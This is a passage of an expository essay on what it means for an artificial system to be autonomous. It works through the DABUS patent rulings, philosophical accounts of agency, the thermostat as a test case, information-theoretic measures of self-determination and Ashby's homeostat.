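# What It Means for an Artificial System to Act Autonomously

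## What "autonomous" means of a person, a machine and a technology

Autonomy means self-government. The word joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and the Greeks used it mainly for cities that made their own laws. Philosophers now apply it to people who act on principles of their own, and engineers apply it to machines that carry out a task without an operator. Some historians and social theorists apply it to technology as a whole, which they believe develops in ways that people do not control. Something can be autonomous in one of these senses but not in the other two.

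The word "autonomous" can matter in practice, as the patent applications for DABUS, an AI system made of artificial neural networks, showed. In 2019 its owner, Stephen Thaler, applied for a patent on a food container and related devices, named DABUS as the inventor, and added that an artificial intelligence had "autonomously generated" the invention. Australia's Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that a machine could not be an inventor. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), a single judge of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed, reasoning that an inventor is an agent that invents, that the agent may be a person or a thing, and that nothing in the Patents Act requires it to be human. According to *Autonomous AI* (2023), a law article prompted by the case, no court in the world had recognised an AI inventor before. Five judges of the same court reversed the decision in *Commissioner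 of Patents v Thaler* (2022), holding that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Act. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in November 2022, as Technology's Legal Edge reported in *Thaler shut down* (2022). The High Court called the case "not the appropriate vehicle" for the question of principle, which Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *High Court denies special leave in AI inventorship case*, interprets as leaving the question open. According to *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, patent law in the United States, the European Union and India also requires an inventor to be a natural person.

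Neither Australian court based its ruling on autonomy alone. The appeal judges relied on the wording and history of the statute, and did not decide whether a human had invented the container. But the 2021 judge did give weight to autonomy, reasoning that machines had been producing patentable results "autonomously or semi-autonomously" for some time and that the law should recognise this. If machines do this and the law still requires a human inventor, there may be nobody who can claim the patent.

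### Person, machine and technology

Ancient writers used the Greek word for city-states, with one exception, recorded in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, where it described an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that it is a modern view that a person's ability to govern herself has moral weight whatever her place in society. In the usual definition, given in the 2003 version of that entry, an autonomous person lives by reasons and motives that she takes as her own and that do not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. In this sense of autonomy, a person's own reasons govern her conduct.

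Immanuel Kant gave the idea its strictest form. He held that a will is autonomous when it is a law to itself and heteronomous when it takes its law from somewhere else. In an example from *About the Groundwork*, a person who pays taxes for fear of a penalty acts heteronomously, while one who pays because it is right acts autonomously. In the *Groundwork* (Early Modern Texts translation), Kant explains that all natural causes are heteronomous because something else sets each of them to work.

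For Kant, an autonomous will is subject to a law. In the Kantian tradition, ethics is an internal constraint that is part of what makes an agent autonomous, so a machine would not become self-governing just by throwing off every rule. Hooker and Kim (2019) observe in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that people nevertheless tend to picture an autonomous machine as one that sets its own agenda free of all constraint, including ethics.

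Engineers use "autonomous" in a more modest sense. According to Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, they mean that a system functions properly without direct human intervention, gathering information through its sensors and acting on it. This is operator independence, in which the machine's program and sensor readings, rather than an operator, govern how it performs a task while it runs. It does not imply independence from the designer who wrote the program or the owner who switched the machine on.

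Operator independence and self-government can each exist without the other. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, notes that people rely on fire, electricity and one another, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly any human would qualify. A machine can work for days without an operator and have no values of its own. Prunkl also argues that giving machines more autonomy does not in itself reduce ours. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to buy groceries, choosing whatever he likes. John acts without her supervision, but Sarah still governs her own life because she delegated the task freely. The same holds when the delegate is a machine. An automated loan decision can narrow a person's options, but the harm comes from the design and use of the system, and would be no smaller if a clerk issued the decision. *Autonomous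 AI* likewise treats "Person Autonomy" and "Machine Autonomy" as separate concepts, and proposes that the law do the same when it considers giving rights to AI systems.

A technology includes more than devices. Electric power, for example, consists of generators and cables, and also of the companies, engineers, customers and regulations that keep them in use. Writers on autonomous technology, such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, asked whether a technology in this broad sense follows a course that the people involved cannot change. Those people are part of the technology, so anyone who claims that it escapes their direction must explain how a course made up of human decisions can be beyond human control. Whether a device runs without an operator does not settle whether people can control the technology. A government could ban washing machines, which run by themselves, while a country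 may find it almost impossible to give up its power grid, which needs operators day and night.

### Automatic and autonomous

A coffee machine also works without an operator once somebody has pressed the button, but few people would call it autonomous. Philosophers have complained that the engineering usage blurs this line between automatic and autonomous machines. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, try to draw it for robots. In their account, an automatic system works under at least some supervision, performs a fixed set of tasks, does not learn or adapt, cannot choose new goals and behaves predictably. Their example is a driverless subway train, which may be very sophisticated but runs through a sequence its engineers laid down. Reversing these traits gives a first sketch of an autonomous robot, which needs no constant supervision,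 learns from its surroundings, can pursue fairly general goals and is rather hard to predict, at least early on.

A system can have some of the properties on this list without the others. A machine that rolls dice to decide its next move is unpredictable but has learned nothing, while a thoroughly trained robot may be predictable because it has learned so much. Goals seem to matter most. Pianca and Santucci reserve "full" autonomy for a system that develops its own final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, and they add that people have so far always supplied these. There is a separate dispute over whether a goal that came from outside can ever become a system's own, and the game-playing program AlphaZero is a clear test case. Spiegel thinks that the boundary of autonomy is fluid and that learning algorithms, which run quite independently of their programmers, are closer to autonomy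 than a coffee machine is.

DABUS is another such case. The 2021 judgment describes a system that randomly disturbs the connections among its networks to form new chains of concepts. It then reinforces chains that are both novel and linked to certain "hot buttons", which are networks chosen beforehand to represent significant outcomes such as pleasure. Early in training, people approved or rejected the system's suggestions, and afterwards it ran freely. Nobody steered it towards the food container, but its standard for keeping or dropping ideas was partly in place before it ran freely. The judge considered DABUS only "semi-autonomous", but accepted that its output was in one sense autonomously generated.

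He distinguished automation from autonomy by asking who sets the goal, whether the system is free to choose how to reach a goal set by a human, and who selects the input data. He then assumed the answers most favourable to autonomy, including that the machine defines its own goal, and concluded that such a system was at least semi-autonomous. The questions are good ones, but the conclusion holds only for a machine that fits the assumptions, and the hot buttons make it doubtful that DABUS defines its own goal.

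### What a claim of autonomy leaves out

"The robot is autonomous" is an incomplete statement, like "the robot is taller". A complete statement specifies which system is autonomous, in what activity, independently of which people or forces, and to what degree. Many disputes about machine autonomy are between people who have filled in these details differently without saying so.

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner maps a flat with its sensors, plans a route, steers round a chair that somebody has moved and returns to its dock to recharge. If the system is the robot, the activity is choosing a route and the other party is the owner, then the robot is highly autonomous, because nobody guides it and the owner cannot predict which way it will go. The same robot is not autonomous at all, relative to the same owner, when the activity is deciding what the cleaning is for, because the owner chose the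 hours, the manufacturer decided that the robot should remove dust, and the robot cannot adopt a different purpose.

Whether a robot counts as autonomous also depends on whom it is supposed to be independent of and what counts as the system. A robot that is independent of its owner may still depend on its manufacturer, who can alter its behaviour with a software update. If the system is whatever keeps the floor clean, it includes the person who empties the dust container and frees the wheels from the fringe of the rug. This larger system does not work without people, even though the robot cleans alone.

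Independence is never complete. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler proposes that self-government in a machine means control over its own behaviour. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in denying that this requires control over every force that acts on it. A footballer does not control the wind but can use it to bend a free kick into the goal. Similarly, the moved chair affects the vacuum cleaner's route without controlling the robot, whereas a person using a remote control would be controlling it.

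Autonomy can be measured on more than one scale. Wheeler builds on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who asked how far a system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the system instead of coming from a designer, and how far the system can examine and change them. The vacuum cleaner scores a little on the first, because it has learned the layout of one flat, and almost nothing on the other two. Pianca and Santucci rank systems by how they handle tasks and goals. A robot that works out for itself how to do an assigned task ranks low. One that picks which tasks to work on from a given set ranks higher, and one that discovers possible goals and chooses among them ranks higher still. Some experimental robots set their own tasks in pursuit of a general goal, such as "be curious", that a programmer gave them. A robot could rank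 high on this scale with little ability to examine its own mechanisms, so a single number for how autonomous a machine is would leave out most of what one wants to know.

### The problem of mental vocabulary

Definitions of personal autonomy use mental terms such as reasons, motives, beliefs and values. Applying these definitions to machines requires deciding first whether machines have such things, so the question about autonomy becomes one about machine minds. Wheeler's chapter illustrates this. He argues that Boden's scales are incomplete because a fully autonomous agent must be able to form and revise its own plan of life. Explaining what makes a plan the agent's own seems to require a theory of the self, and perhaps one of consciousness, and both raise some of the hardest problems in philosophy.

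Those who accept the mental definition can quickly decide whether a machine is autonomous. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, told a symposium in Montreal in May 2026 that large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents in any meaningful sense, as Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that present AI systems are autonomous, partly because they lack critical self-reflection, but leave open that future systems might be. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, warns that arguments of this general type can use "autonomous" as a mark of what is human, which rules machines out before anyone examines them. That objection is fair against someone who builds humanity into the definition, but it has less force against Hattiangadi, who argues from how language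 models work, as statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text. One may still doubt that this description rules out beliefs.

The DABUS judges faced the same difficulty in law. In 2021, the first judge found that the legislation did not require a mental act, and he was wary of the very notion of one. He wrote that anyone who defines thought as something that goes on in the human cerebral cortex has "conveniently defined away the problem at hand". The appeal court later found that patent law presupposes an invention "arising from the mind of a natural person or persons".

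The obvious alternative is to define autonomy by behaviour alone, but this can include too much. If acting without outside direction is enough, the coffee machine qualifies. Requiring order that arises from within does not help much either, since Wheeler points out that slime moulds and certain chemical reactions organise themselves with nothing in charge. At the Montreal symposium, the computer scientist Tegan Maharaj offered a more selective list of observable features: goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct impact on the world and flexible behaviour. This list excludes the coffee machine, but using it requires a way to tell when behaviour is directed at a goal. The natural way to describe such behaviour is to say that the system *wants* something, which brings back the mental words.

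Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, suggested at the same meeting that agency has levels. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Beliefs and desires enter only at the next level, and reflection on them at the level above that. If he is right, it should be possible to explain what a goal is, and what makes it a system's own, without first settling whether the system has a mind. Several accounts attempt this, some based on feedback or how a system maintains itself, others on where its goals come from. A thermostat, a living cell, a chess-playing program and a guided weapon are different enough to test whether these accounts are too broad or too narrow.

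## The thermostat: describing self-control without mental words

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature while the people in it do other things. It appears to have a goal, yet few people believe it has a mind, so it is a convenient case for testing whether an explanation of self-control needs mental vocabulary.

### The feedback loop

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described a simple thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when the room is a degree above. Between those temperatures, it leaves the heat as it is.

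Suppose the dial is set to 20°C. When the room cools to 19°C, the switch closes and the boiler starts. The boiler keeps running as the room warms past 20°C, because the switch does not change between 19°C and 21°C. At 21°C the switch opens and the boiler stops. The room then loses heat through its walls and windows until it is back at 19°C, and the cycle starts again. The temperature controls the heating, which in turn changes the temperature. Engineers call this loop negative feedback, because each change in the heating works against the deviation that caused it.

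Without the middle band, the boiler might switch on and off every few seconds. The band also gives the thermostat a very small memory. At 20°C the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 19°C or 21°C, so the present temperature alone is not enough to predict what the heating will do.

A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight also works without an operator, but it has no feedback loop. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat runs the boiler for longer, while the timer still stops it at eight. This suggests that an observer can identify a system's goal by disturbing the system in several ways and seeing which quantity it brings back to the same value. For the thermostat, that quantity is the temperature at its sensor, even if the owner wants to control the temperature of the whole room. A hot lamp next to the sensor will keep the boiler off and leave the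 rest of the room cold.

A thermostat switches the boiler on and off from hour to hour, following a set temperature and a switching rule, without input from the occupant. But the occupant chose the temperature, the manufacturer chose the rule, and the thermostat cannot change either. It therefore has operator independence but not self-government in Kant's sense.

### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

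McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to his thermostat (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke, but he still considered the ascription legitimate. In his view, saying that a machine believes something is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

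He preferred to ascribe the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for a system's behaviour. He therefore ascribed to his thermostat no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on, and none at all to a stone. He found it hard to ascribe any to a car, although a car is far more complex than a thermostat.

McCarthy's best illustration was the heating in his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't". The mental words helped to separate wrong readings from failed actions, a distinction a plumber needs. They are a convenience here, because an engineer could draw the same distinction by asking whether a sensor gave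 a false reading or a valve failed to move.

The philosopher John Searle thought the idea absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he called it his favourite among the exaggerated claims that people have made for computers. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book for arranging the symbols. The answers might convince a Chinese speaker outside, yet the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. By the same reasoning, calling a switch position a belief may be useful, but that does not show that the position means anything to the thermostat. McCarthy conceded part of this. He saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to our language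 and not to the device.

Daniel Dennett gave the most developed defence of such ascriptions. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one relies on what it was built to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act as if it had them. A person playing a chess program, for example, can expect it to save its queen without tracing its circuits. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, then the system has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

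One objection is that usefulness depends on what the observer knows, and whether something has a mind should not. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs all concern the limits of human knowledge. For instance, people can seldom observe the full state of a running program, and simulating it may take far too long. Talk of a thermostat's beliefs might help a puzzled householder, but it adds nothing for an engineer with a wiring diagram. Dennett replied that the patterns described by such talk are really there. Someone who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body, without any notion of beliefs or desires, would fail to see that a phone call and a typed message can both be orders for the same shares.

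This reply works better for stockbrokers than for thermostats, because "on when cold, off when hot" captures the whole pattern in a thermostat's behaviour. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, warn that the intentional stance is also little help to people trying to find out what they are talking to, because unaided common sense cannot reliably detect agents among sophisticated AI systems. A chatbot may invite mental descriptions because its makers designed it to.

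### Levels of abstraction

If people cannot agree on what it takes to have a belief, it may be better to define agents without the word. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, did so in order to discuss what they call "mind-less morality", the good or evil that a system can do without mental states, free will or responsibility. They give three criteria for an agent:

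- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets each criterion depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features someone has chosen to describe it. "Autonomy" here is only one part of agency, and it requires much less than self-government.

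At a level where the observer can see the room temperature and whether the heating is on, McCarthy's thermostat meets one of the three criteria. It is interactive because it responds to the temperature. It is not autonomous because it switches only after the temperature changes. In the middle band it holds its state without prompting, but autonomy requires changing state without prompting. It is not adaptable because its switching rule stays the same.

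An occupant without a thermometer can see only the dial and the radiator. The radiator responds to the dial, but it also comes on when nobody has touched the dial. At this level of description, the thermostat is both interactive and autonomous. The device is the same as before, but the description no longer includes the stimulus, which is the room temperature.

Whether a thermostat is adaptable also depends on the level of abstraction. Some thermostats learn how long a house takes to warm up and start the boiler earlier on cold mornings. The occupant sees a changed rule, while the designer sees a fixed learning procedure that has stored a new number, which is only a change of state. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, distinguishes the user's level of abstraction from the designer's and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever become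 so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. At a sufficiently detailed level, any program on an ordinary computer runs by fixed rules, so the criterion of adaptability can be applied only after someone decides which parts of the program count as its rules.

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca objects that the three criteria are too broad. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus fetches food, nerves in the arm determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. An arm responds to touch, moves without the brain directing it and adjusts its movements, so it seems to meet all three criteria. But Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm's movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing, and that an AI system's behaviour likewise makes sense only in relation to the people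 who use it.

Defenders of the criteria could accept that the arm is an agent, and some researchers do treat it as a separate cognitive system. The example shows a more serious problem with boundaries, because the three criteria apply to whatever system we pick but don't help us choose between the arm and the octopus, or between the thermostat and the whole heating system.

Floridi (2023) later applied his separation of agency from mind to language models. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* argues that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything. Floridi contrasts AI with a sea wave, which makes a difference to the world but cannot learn to make a better one. By that comparison, an ordinary thermostat falls somewhere between the two. It corrects deviations, which a wave does not, but it always corrects them in the same way.

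Floridi supported the "without intelligence" half of his thesis with mistakes that ChatGPT made in January 2023, such as failing to work out that the only daughter of Laura's mother is Laura. Those mistakes are a poor guide to later models, but his thesis does not depend on them, since he could describe any later success as more agency without understanding. The disagreement is over whether success at varied and unfamiliar problems could ever count as intelligence. Striano suggests in *Can artificial agents act?* that the answer probably depends on how one defines the word. Capable AI systems have some intelligence if the word means solving problems, but if it requires a grasp of meaning, solving more problems can't show whether they have it.

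### Acting on what it will sense next

Feedback distinguishes a thermostat from a timer, but Floridi and Sanders do not mention it. Franklin and Graesser's earlier definition, in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), is built around feedback. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and acts on it over time. It does so in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later.

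The last condition rules out many ordinary programs. A payroll program reads in hours and prints payslips, but it is not an agent, because the payslips do not normally affect what it reads next and the program stops after each run until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as a person types might qualify. Under this definition, agency also depends on the environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

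A thermostat and a bacterium both meet every part of this definition. Franklin and Graesser accept both results, remarking that odd things happen at the extremes of a definition. They concede that the class is too large to be useful and suggest narrowing it for particular purposes by adding properties such as learning, mobility or communication.

The thermostat thus passes Franklin and Graesser's test but fails Floridi and Sanders's, at least when the observer can see the temperature. The two tests are independent. A program that kept rewriting its own rules, but whose output never affected its later input, might satisfy Floridi and Sanders while failing Franklin and Graesser. Because agents vary so much, Symons and Abumusab reject the search for a single threshold that divides agents from everything else. They propose studying agency along several dimensions, each of which comes in degrees.

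The weakest part of Franklin and Graesser's definition is the phrase "own agenda". They count both evolved drives and designed-in goals as agendas. The thermostat's agenda is therefore its own only in the sense that the thermostat carries it out, which is too weak a sense for a theory of self-government.

### Reference frames

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set a higher standard in *Defining agency* (2009). They require that a system define its own individuality, that it be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, and that it regulate this activity by some norm. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recast the definition as four conditions. The authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their conditions are:

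- *Individuality*: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- *Source of action*: the system originates its own actions.
- *Normativity*: it has a goal or norm.
- *Adaptivity*: it uses its inputs to steer towards that goal.

They then argue that applying any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. Together, these four choices make up a reference frame.

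The choice of boundary is the easiest to see. The boundary can enclose the thermostat alone or include the boiler and radiators. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who may use it as an extension of the hand or treat it as another object in the room. For a learning program that contains a neural network, the boundary might enclose the entire network or only its last few layers, and that choice can change quantities such as the best strategy available to the program.

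The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it has not acted, while a bird that flaps its wings has. A thermostat is harder to classify. If the description includes only the switch and the boiler, the switch starts the heating. If it also includes the temperature and the dial, the switch looks like a link in a chain that began with the weather or the occupant. Researchers who define agents by cause and effect accept that their results depend on the variables they choose.

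Goals are a bigger problem, because any behaviour fits some goal. One could say that a rock rolling downhill has the goal of reaching the bottom. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20°C, and note that one can credit it with the goal of doing so. The same problem arises mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour which rewards it is pursuing. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is equally good, so this trivial assignment is consistent with anything the system does. Researchers have to add a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, before behaviour can be evidence for one goal over another.

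Whether an observer calls a system adaptive also depends on what they count as a change. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it follows a fixed rule, so the same input and stored state always produce the same output. An observer will therefore call it adaptive unless they require the rule itself to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. If they are right, a dispute over whether the thermostat is an agent may only be a dispute over how to describe it. But a property can be relative without being arbitrary, as velocity is. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track. Anyone may use either frame, but once the frame is fixed, the speed is a matter of fact.

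Agency resembles velocity in this respect. Once we choose a boundary, a set of causes, a test for goals and a definition of change, whether the thermostat qualifies as an agent is a matter of fact. But physics also has a formula for converting a velocity in one frame into the velocity in another, and some quantities, such as the distance between two cars at a given moment in everyday mechanics, are the same in both. No comparable formula exists for agency. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work.

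Frames for agency also differ in quality more than frames for velocity do. If we say that a rock's goal is to do whatever it does, we rule nothing out and can predict nothing. If we say that a thermostat's goal is to keep its sensor at 20°C, we can predict that the boiler will run longer with a window open and less when the oven is on. These predictions will fail if the thermostat's switch is stuck. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett, might serve as a principle for choosing a frame. Their argument establishes that a verdict on agency is relative to a frame, but not that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

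Their argument about boundaries also depends on how they restated the definition. In the 2009 version, a system must define its own individuality, and the norm it follows must come from within. A living cell arguably does this through organisational closure, in which its parts produce one another. If so, an observer cannot put the boundary just anywhere. The thermostat meets neither condition, because a factory made its case and the occupant chose its set temperature.

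### Measuring self-determination in bits

One way to reduce the observer's freedom is to calculate how far a system determines its own future. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure that could pick out living individuals from measurements alone, even for visitors to a distant planet with little idea what life there looks like. The visitors would divide their measurements into a system and its environment in various ways, and for each division calculate how much the system's present state helps predict its next state. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, traces this line of work, including earlier papers by Bertschinger and colleagues in 2006 and 2008, to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela.

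The unit is the bit, the uncertainty removed by learning the result of a fair coin toss. Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the environment's present state. I(S′;S|E) is the average number of bits that an observer who already knows E learns about S′ from S. I(S′;S) is the average number learned by an observer who does not know E. Krakauer and colleagues treat both quantities as measures of autonomy.

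Consider a heater that is on or off with equal chance, in a room whose temperature is cold, middle or hot with equal chance. For simplicity, assume that the temperature is independent of whether the heater is on. Three devices give very different results:

1. A *banded heater* follows McCarthy's rule. If the room is cold it will be on next, and if the room is hot it will be off, so in these cases its present state adds nothing to what the observer knows. In the middle band it keeps its state, so its present state settles the next one and is worth 1 bit. The average is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or 1/3 bit.
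2. A *single-threshold heater* is on when the room is cold and off otherwise. The temperature settles everything and the score is 0.
3. A *stuck switch* stays in whatever position it is in, and the observer does not know beforehand which position that is. Its present state settles the next one at every temperature, so it scores 1 bit.

An observer who can't see the thermometer must predict the heater's next state from its current state alone. If the banded heater is on, it will stay on if the room is cold or middle, which has a probability of 2/3, and turn off if the room is hot. The remaining uncertainty is −(2/3)log₂(2/3) − (1/3)log₂(1/3), or about 0.92 bits, and by symmetry it is the same if the heater is off. Before looking at the heater, the observer was uncertain by 1 bit, so I(S′;S) is only about 0.08 bits.

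| Device | Temperature known, I(S′;S given E) | Temperature unknown, I(S′;S) |
|---|---|---|
| Banded heater | 1/3 bit | about 0.08 bit |
| Single-threshold heater | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck switch, position unknown | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two measures give different results for the banded heater because its state affects the outcome only when the room is in the middle band. An observer with a thermometer can tell when that is, but one without has to average over all three temperatures, including the two at which the heater's state makes no difference. Krakauer and colleagues call such a case complementary, meaning that the system and its environment predict the next state far better together than either does alone. The first column measures how much knowing the heater's state improves a prediction based on temperature, and the second measures how well the state predicts the future by itself.

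The example also omits the feedback loop, because the heater never warms the room. To restore the loop, suppose a full cycle takes twenty readings: nine in the middle band while the room warms, one hot, nine in the middle band while it cools, and one cold. The banded heater now scores 0.9 bit when the temperature is known and about 0.53 bit when it isn't. If the observer keeps only every fifth reading, timed to catch the hot and cold ones, the scores for the same heater in the same room fall to 0.5 bit and 0. The interval between readings is therefore part of the reference frame. Krakauer and colleagues say the choice of time scale is critical, and they hope their procedure will help find the right one.

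They show that when an observer moves something from the environment into the system, neither measure of autonomy can decrease. This is a modest counterpart to the conversion formulas of physics, since it relates results from two different frames. But because enlarging a system never lowers its score on either measure, the procedure needs a rule for when to stop. They propose enlarging the system as long as this improves the prediction of its future, and treating anything that doesn't improve the prediction as environment.

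The stuck switch is the most awkward result. It scores 1 bit only because the observer does not know which position it is stuck in, and a switch known to be stuck on would score 0. Even granting that uncertainty, it is strange that a broken device gets the highest score in the table. Its next state depends only on its present state, which is self-determination in the plainest sense, but it responds to nothing and will leave a room freezing or overheated indefinitely. The single-threshold heater scores 0, yet in a real room it would hold the temperature fairly steady, though it would switch more often than the banded heater. A high score is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for control.

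The stuck switch determines its own state but regulates nothing, so self-determination is not the same as autonomy. Self-government requires something to govern and a standard by which the governing can succeed or fail. Biehl has a related difficulty defining agents mathematically within simple simulated worlds. He defines an entity as a pattern in which every part makes the other parts more probable, and observes that a soap bubble fits this definition. He then defines action and perception, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined.

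Krakauer and colleagues add a requirement of robustness. They suggest that an individual needs mechanisms that monitor its internal states and keep deviations small, and that these mechanisms help distinguish living things from other physical objects that merely persist. The stuck switch has no such mechanism. A working thermostat keeps deviations small in the room's temperature but not in its own state. If its contacts corrode or somebody cuts the wire to the boiler, it cannot repair the damage.

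## Ashby's homeostat and the living cell: autonomy as self-maintenance

A thermostat wired the wrong way round would heat a hot room and let a cold one get colder until somebody fixed the wiring. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from this kind of fault by changing its own connections. He called it the homeostat, after homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the way a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions nearly constant. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) recounts that Ashby first wrote about the design in his notebook in November 1946 and built it from military surplus parts. For a while, magazines and radio programmes presented it as an "artificial brain".

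Ashby wanted to explain animal learning without assuming a purpose in advance. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he proposed that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables, the quantities on which its life depends, within certain limits. Human blood, for example, should contain between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent glucose. When the level falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. Ashby rejected the idea that behaviour is adaptive when an animal responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" could only mean as the experimenter thinks it should.

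That mechanism is inborn, but Ashby was more interested in learned ones. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it or walk straight into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves back if the fire burns hotter. Ashby asked what mechanism could turn the kitten into the experienced cat when nobody tells it the right distance.

### Four magnets and 390,625 settings

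The homeostat has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that can swing to either side of a central position. The further a magnet swings, the stronger the current its unit sends to the other three, and these currents push the other magnets. The units' settings determine the direction and strength of each push. With some settings, the magnets come to rest at the centre and return there if moved, while with others each swing causes a larger one and the magnets move further and further from the centre.

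Ashby could choose the settings by hand, but he also gave each unit a rotary switch with 25 positions, each of which put different electrical components into the circuit. He took the components' values from a published table of random numbers. A unit's switch moves only when its magnet swings more than about 45° from the centre. A relay then closes, and the switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back within that range. The four switches together allow 390,625 combinations.

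In one test, Ashby used a single unit that fed its current back to itself. When he reversed the connection, the magnet became unstable, and the first new switch position stabilized it. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. If half the positions stabilize a single unit, the search will take two attempts on average and begin with three failures one time in eight.

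Ashby thought of another test only after he had built the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, so the new combination had depended on the fibre.

Blind search becomes slow in a large system. If each unit has an even chance of landing on a suitable position and all must do so at once, four units would need 16 attempts on average, but twenty would need about a million. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot controlled by Ashby's original design and likewise found that adding units lengthened the process. An animal that reset its whole brain at random after every mistake would probably die before it learned anything, so the homeostat can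 be at most part of an explanation of learning.

### Ultrastability

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. It has two kinds of feedback. The first works all the time, as the magnets correct one another's deviations through the existing connections. The second works only when a variable leaves its limits, and it changes the connections until the variable is back within them. A thermostat has the first kind but not the second.

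Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, an ordinary automatic pilot will keep making any small roll larger. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll passed a set limit, the homeostat would start changing its connections, and it would level the plane if it found a suitable combination in time.

The homeostat's connections control its magnets, and its stepping rule controls the connections. The machine is independent of an operator, and to some extent of its designer, since Ashby did not have to know which combination of connections would work. But he chose the centre as the point the magnets return to and 45° as the limit, and the machine cannot change either. It is more independent of its operator than a thermostat is, but its designer still sets its goal.

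Whether the homeostat changes its own rules depends on the level of abstraction, as with a thermostat that learns. Someone who sees only the magnets sees their behaviour change for no visible reason, but someone who can also see the switches finds that the changes follow a fixed rule. Ashby used this to reconcile the view that living things are strictly determined with the view that they are capable of spontaneous change.

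Ashby also explained punishment without mental words. Acting as a trainer, he pushed the first magnet and watched the second. If the second moved the same way as the first, he forced a third magnet past its limit, which made the switches step. After two such punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it kept doing so in later trials. Punishing the machine, in this sense, means making its present settings unstable. The same procedure could have trained the magnets to move together, so it was Ashby who decided which behaviour was correct.

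### A cell makes its own parts

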